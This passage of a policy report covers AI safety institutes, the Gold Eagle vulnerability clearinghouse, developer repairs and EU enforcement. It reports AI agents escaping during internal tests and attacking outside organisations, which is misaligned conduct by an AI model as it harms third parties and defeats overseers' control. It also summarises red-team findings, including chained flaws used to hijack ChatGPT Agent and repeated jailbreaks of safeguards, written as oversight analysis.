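Supporters of the licensing model can reply that competition encourages auditors to improve their methods, and that a developer knows which firm understands its systems. Both points are somewhat persuasive while the methods are so new. As a compromise, the clearinghouse could list three accredited firms and pick one, allowing the developer one objection, with reasons. This would be better than letting the developer propose the three firms, because it could choose lenient ones.

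### Gold Eagle

The US government has built what it calls a clearinghouse only for the third job, handling security flaws. Executive Order 14409, which also set up the voluntary review of frontier models, directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with industry. Without coordination, software makers would struggle to keep up with the flaws that models such as Claude Mythos Preview can find.

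The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Pentagon run it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Its tasks are to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, decide which are most urgent and help distribute fixes, but it can't order anyone to fix anything. At launch the government had not explained which agency would manage the daily work or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

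In August, CISA and the Treasury launched the software. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes how it sorts incoming reports. Suppose forty people using the same AI model all find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use. Gold Eagle is meant to confirm that the flaw is real and combine the duplicates, so that the program's maker receives one good report instead of forty. If the report meets the requirements, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, the system CISA already used to tell software makers about flaws before the public learns of them.

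Gold Eagle is a modest addition to an existing system, which may be the right way to start. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts found the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. There seem to be no public figures yet on how many flaws it has handled or how quickly they were fixed.

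Getting fixes to small organisations will probably be the hardest part. Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI cybersecurity executive, warned in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* that a flood of technical findings will not help organisations that lack the staff to respond. A large bank can install an urgent update overnight, but a rural hospital with one technician may need someone to tell it which two of that week's two hundred warnings matter.

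Keeping the reports secret is also a serious problem, because a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would be extremely useful to a hostile government. The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a leak by storing each flaw separately, giving each software maker only the reports about its own products, and deleting the technical details once a fix is widely installed.

Companies also need to know what the government may do with their reports. The order required the Treasury to consult several agencies, including the NSA. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so a company could reasonably ask whether the agency may exploit a flaw before the maker fixes it. Legal protection for sharing is another concern. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in July that the main protections, from a 2015 law, were authorised only until 30 September 2026. If they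 lapse, a company's lawyers may tell it not to share its findings.

Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. It does not report whether an AI model is safe, and a model that is good at finding these flaws could be dangerous if attackers used it. An institute's tests could help the clearinghouse prepare. For example, if testers find that a new model is unusually good at attacking one type of router, the clearinghouse could look for flaws in those routers first.

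### Capture, shortages and duplication

Members can capture a clearinghouse even when it is formally independent. If six developers each pay a sixth of its budget and any of them can leave, its staff will hesitate to displease any of them. This risk is greatest under an opt-in scheme. Multi-year funding commitments would reduce it, as would giving developers only a minority of board seats. Excluding developers altogether would go too far, because the clearinghouse needs their advice on how to run an audit without exposing trade secrets.

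A single assignment office would also know which developer is preparing a launch, who is auditing the model and when. That information is worth money to competitors and investors. The office doesn't need the model or the auditor's working papers, so it should not collect them. A leak might then annoy the developer by revealing that an audit is under way, but it wouldn't reveal how to build or misuse the model.

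Accreditation may be slow. In March 2024 Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, said a well-functioning system of AI audits could take years to build, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). Part of the delay is scientific. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An accreditor could avoid committing to methods too early by starting with provisional licences, renewed every year, for subjects such as hacking, where it is fairly easy to check whether an applicant found a planted flaw.

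There are too few auditors, and the size of the shortage depends on what an audit covers. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine claims about one kind of risk. Suppose six developers each need three audits of that size a year. The 18 audits would take 432 person-months, or 36 people working full time. Adding similar audits for hacking and biology would raise the number to 108, about as many people as UK AISI has on its technical staff. A rich country could eventually find 108 capable people, but finding them quickly would mean taking many from developers and institutes. That would weaken the other testers and bring in auditors with ties to the companies they examine.

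This is also the best reason to worry that a clearinghouse would duplicate the institutes. If both hire the same experts to run the same tests, the public gains little beyond a second chance to catch mistakes, and CAISI has little money to waste. Third Way presents vetting through CAISI and through private verification organisations as two of the strongest options. The institutes and a clearinghouse could also work together, because a clearinghouse needs someone to do the job that the technical staff did in Gujarat.

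An institute would suit that job because it has no clients to lose. It could repeat parts of one in five private audits, chosen at random after the auditor has finished, which would mean about four rechecks a year if there were 18 audits. If the rechecks usually caught an omission, the chance of discovery would exceed 16 per cent, the point in the worked example at which honesty became the better choice even for an auditor that depended on the developer for its next contract.

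## What happens after a test: advice, release decisions and legal duties

A test result can lead a developer to repair a fault or change a release. It can also lead a government to warn people and prepare, or give a regulator grounds to enforce a legal duty. There is good public evidence of repairs, mixed evidence of government action, and almost none yet of enforcement that began with an institute's test. However, a company describing its own repairs has a reason to make them sound quick and complete.

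### Repairs by developers

The best-documented repairs date from the summer of 2025. In July, CAISI's staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker. The testers then combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

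UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May to August, its staff met with OpenAI staff about once a week. The institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested them again. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its rules or to retrain its filters. CEPA says OpenAI fixed every fault before release, but OpenAI did not go that far in its own account.

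UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the faults would have been much harder to find without these advantages, which a criminal would lack, so the repairs probably removed less danger than the number of reports suggests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work by both institutes on the filters that protect Claude. The testers found several ways around the filters, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched individual weaknesses, but one attack led it to redesign the safeguards, because a patch would have left related attacks possible. The redesign is stronger evidence of the institutes' influence than the patches are, since a company is unlikely to rebuild a working system just to please a tester.

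Almost all of these details come from the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a statement from NIST both confirm the collaboration but refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The press added little independent evidence. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers had first dismissed the two flaws as useless, but OpenAI attributed that judgement to CAISI. The institutes' confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies made up the repairs, but does not show how well each one worked.

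UK AISI measured a rise of about 40-fold in the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, as one would expect if repairs accumulated. But developers were also improving their safeguards without the institute's help. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on its biological safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also reports that protections still vary widely between systems.

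The number of models an institute has tested, such as DSIT's figure of more than 30, measures how much testing it has done, not the effect of that testing. An institute could measure the effect more directly by repeating its old attacks on each new version of a model and publishing the share that still succeed, without having to describe the attacks.

### Release decisions

There seems to be no public case in which a safety institute's finding stopped a release. UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and developers have released those systems anyway. A company may reasonably accept a weakness that takes an expert many hours to exploit, but in these cases the developers decided how much risk to accept on behalf of everyone else.

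On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would postpone the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, Associated Press reported. Two days earlier, Andy Burnham had questioned him about the risks after talking to UK AISI. The British warning may have contributed to the decision, but Anthropic also had the summer's incidents with its own agents to consider, and no public evidence connects the delay to a particular test.

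Even the most drastic government intervention so far, the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June, apparently followed a report from Amazon rather than a formal test.

### Government warnings and preparation

The link between an institute's advice and a government's response is clearest in Britain, because the prime minister described it himself. Burnham told MPs that UK AISI believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street.

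UK AISI was one of several sources of Burnham's concern. He had spoken to the heads of AI companies, and a cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The government was treating the attack as AI-enabled, although investigators had not established who was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. So Burnham might have set up the committee even without the institute's letter. The NCSC's warning to companies the next day is easier to trace to the institute, because it drew directly on UK AISI's Zero Energy tests.

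The government had begun preparing earlier. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it had fixed more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its own systems. It was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities, and working with UK AISI and the NCSC on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

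The repairs were concrete, but the rest of the announcement was mostly intentions. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that it contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She also pointed out that a duty to report incidents might apply only to victims, such as a hospital, and not to the company whose agent attacked them.

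### What the EU's AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, rather than only advise. Under these rules, providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, hacking and loss of control. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office's main powers are to demand technical documents, evaluate models, require corrective steps and impose fines.

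Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents and information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office can appoint independent experts to do this and can require access to the model, which UK AISI has to negotiate for. It is less clear whether the office could make a company prepare a version without safeguards.

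If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. In an extreme case, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

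The Act sets out general duties, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test each of their most advanced models, in addition to the company's own tests. A company does not need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

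The shortage of evaluators could make the second exception important. If three developers launch models in the same month and only two teams are qualified to test biological risks, one developer may truthfully report that it found nobody. A developer that dislikes scrutiny could search half-heartedly and report the same thing. The AI Office would have to ask whom the developer approached, when, and on what terms. The developer also chooses the evaluator, so the code leaves in place the conflict of interest that a clearinghouse is supposed to remove.

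In an open letter in November 2026, several civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example on evaluation results and the use of computing power (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has started to build this capacity by setting up secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself and by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support the work.

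### Which powers the EU has used

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably the better source because his firm represents providers. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

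In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The requests concerned incidents that summer in which the companies' agents attacked outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

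Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or perhaps January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

| Power | Public record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | Used since August |
| Evaluate a model | No known use; test environments in preparation |
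| Require corrective steps | No known use |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No known use |
| Fine a provider of a general-purpose model | No known use |

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act contains exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during that research. If this argument fails, the EU's strongest powers will apply mainly once a model is on the market, which may be too late if the model can cause harm during testing.

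The companies discovered and disclosed the incidents themselves, so the requests also did not begin with a finding by the AI Office or a national institute. Europe has therefore shown that a regulator can demand answers, but not yet that it can use a test result to get a model changed.

### Duties outside the EU

No other jurisdiction in the table has a public law written to let a single body both test frontier models and withdraw them.

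| Jurisdiction | Main commitment or duty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce severe risks, and answer the AI Office | Binding, with fines |
| Illinois | Annual audits from 2028 under SB 315 | State legislation |
| United States, federal | White House Accord: internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by UK AISI | None |

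Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo an outside audit every year. An annual audit is not the same as testing each model before release, since a developer that passes in January could launch three new models before the next audit. The audit's value also depends on the standard the auditor uses. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this point about a similar audit that OpenAI proposed, which would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a lax framework could fully comply.

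Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The outside auditor they promised could uncover serious faults, but the accord gives nobody the power to act on them. A company that breaks its promise faces only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That displeasure may be a considerable threat, given what happened to Anthropic in June, but it is unpredictable.

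Britain still had no government bill on frontier AI in early December. In August Narayan said he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it became the right mechanism, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Burnham's announcements at the end of November added a Cabinet committee and an international plan but placed no new duty on developers.

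A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system able to seriously damage Britain's security. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to make much progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, because it lacked government support.

### OpenAI's proposal for compulsory tests

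In June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to make CAISI testing compulsory for the most powerful models before release. Its plan also included independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examined the plan clause by clause and found that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could launch its model if CAISI missed a deadline.

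The plan's force would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity. If a thorough test takes four people six weeks and CAISI has 12 testers, it can run three tests at once. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released five models between them. If the law had covered all five and set a deadline of six weeks, two could have reached the market without a test. H.R. 9363, the bill to establish CAISI in law, would double its annual budget to $20 million. That might pay for enough testers in an ordinary month, but perhaps not in a month like September 2026.

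Khan's other main concern is that Congress could set aside state laws years before the federal tests meant to replace them work. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, but CAISI would still have to develop methods for measuring some of those risks, such as loss of control. In the meantime, California's SB 53, which is already in force, could lose its effect. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule until the federal test that replaces it is ready.

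Anthropic published a stricter plan eight days after OpenAI's. It would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests, and is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Both companies want tests to be compulsory, but they disagree about what should happen when a model does badly.

In the same week as OpenAI's plan, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in Congress of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Their win may make compulsory testing more likely, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

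### Would power end cooperation?

The repairs of 2025 are the best argument for leaving institutes without the power to block products. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI's tests and let it see unfinished safeguards. Anthropic gave the testers its own notes on known weaknesses and was in daily contact with them at critical times. A company might stop volunteering such help if the testers could use what they learned to block its next product. Its lawyers would want to check every message, and a repair that took one day in 2025 might take weeks.

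In a 2024 report for the Tony Blair Institute, a group of researchers made a related case. They urged the British government to resist calls to make the institute a regulator and to keep it as an independent body, at arm's length from ministers and focused on science. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, the experts who helped develop the report included people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Their experience is relevant, but their employers would also benefit from a tester that could not stop a launch.

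The European evidence is mixed. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before they became public. This was days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, so the prospect of enforcement did not stop the companies from disclosing the incidents. But the office later found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Companies may well keep talking to a regulator while telling it less than they would tell a tester they regard as a partner.

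### Would compulsory tests favour large companies?

The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had business reasons as well as safety concerns for supporting compulsory reviews. Such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheap Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, out of the American market.

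How much the rules would hurt small companies depends on details that OpenAI left open. Khan compares the audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the leading developers. A six-week delay might cost OpenAI some sales, but the same delay could use up the last of a small company's money.

This is a good objection to charging every company the same fee or testing every model, but a weaker one to compulsory testing itself. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. A high threshold would exempt almost everyone else, and the government could pay for the tests. It could also give a company's first frontier model priority in the queue. Open-weight models are harder to accommodate. Their developers cannot recall them, which is a safety reason to test them strictly, even though strict testing would also help those developers' American competitors.

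### How much advice achieves without consequences

One good argument for binding power is that voluntary cooperation has worked best on faults that developers could fix easily. OpenAI lost very little by repairing two flaws in a day, but delaying a flagship model for months could drive away customers and investors. Nobody has seen how a developer responds when a tester without binding power advises it to accept a loss that large.

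The second is that advice leaves the public with no remedy if a company ignores it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that British regulators cannot require tests before a model is released or block the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. A columnist in Mint wrote that many UK AISI staff privately want the government to intervene more, but that strict non-disclosure agreements keep them from speaking openly.

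Advice is still useful when it isn't legally binding, because users are better off if a company voluntarily fixes a fault in a day than if it fights the matter in court for a year. But the record shows only that developers accept advice that is easy to follow, so it would be unwise to assume they will also accept advice that requires major sacrifices.

### Separating the tester from the regulator

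A middle course would leave testing to an institute and give a separate body the power to act. The House of Commons business committee wants a new regulator to act on UK AISI's evidence and ministers to decide which risks society should accept, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The regulator could block a release, require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or tests, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

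The human rights committee prefers a single oversight body, which would also set codes of practice and take up concerns about ordinary uses of AI. This would make it simpler for the public to know where to complain. The business committee's plan protects the testers better, because UK AISI would not have to defend a ban in court or negotiate over a fine.

In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends improvements but cannot order them, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. The Department of Transportation has to answer the board's recommendations within 90 days. A similar duty would suit AI. If UK AISI advised against a release, the regulator would have to accept the advice or explain in public why it disagreed, leaving out any dangerous details.

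Separating the institute from the regulator will not reassure companies if the institute passes on everything they tell it. One solution would be for the institute to keep its informal work on unfinished safeguards confidential, as it does now, but send the regulator a formal report on the version the company intends to release. Confidentiality would need an exception for immediate dangers, such as an agent that had already escaped, and the law would have to define that exception narrowly enough that engineers would still talk to the institute.

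The regulator would also need its own technical staff. Without them, it would either approve whatever the institute recommended, so that the two were separate only formally, or be at a disadvantage against a company with hundreds of experts. Ten or twenty people who could read transcripts and question a token budget might be enough, but the regulator would have to hire them from the small group that institutes and auditors already compete for.

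The law would also have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which will be common because no test can prove a model safe. A company would gain from a test that runs out of time if the regulator had to prove danger, but it might never be able to release a useful model if it had to prove safety itself. A workable rule might require the company to show that it gave the testers adequate access and time, so that it could not gain by obstructing the test. The regulator would then have to give reasons for any further delay, and could not hold back a model indefinitely over remaining uncertainty alone.
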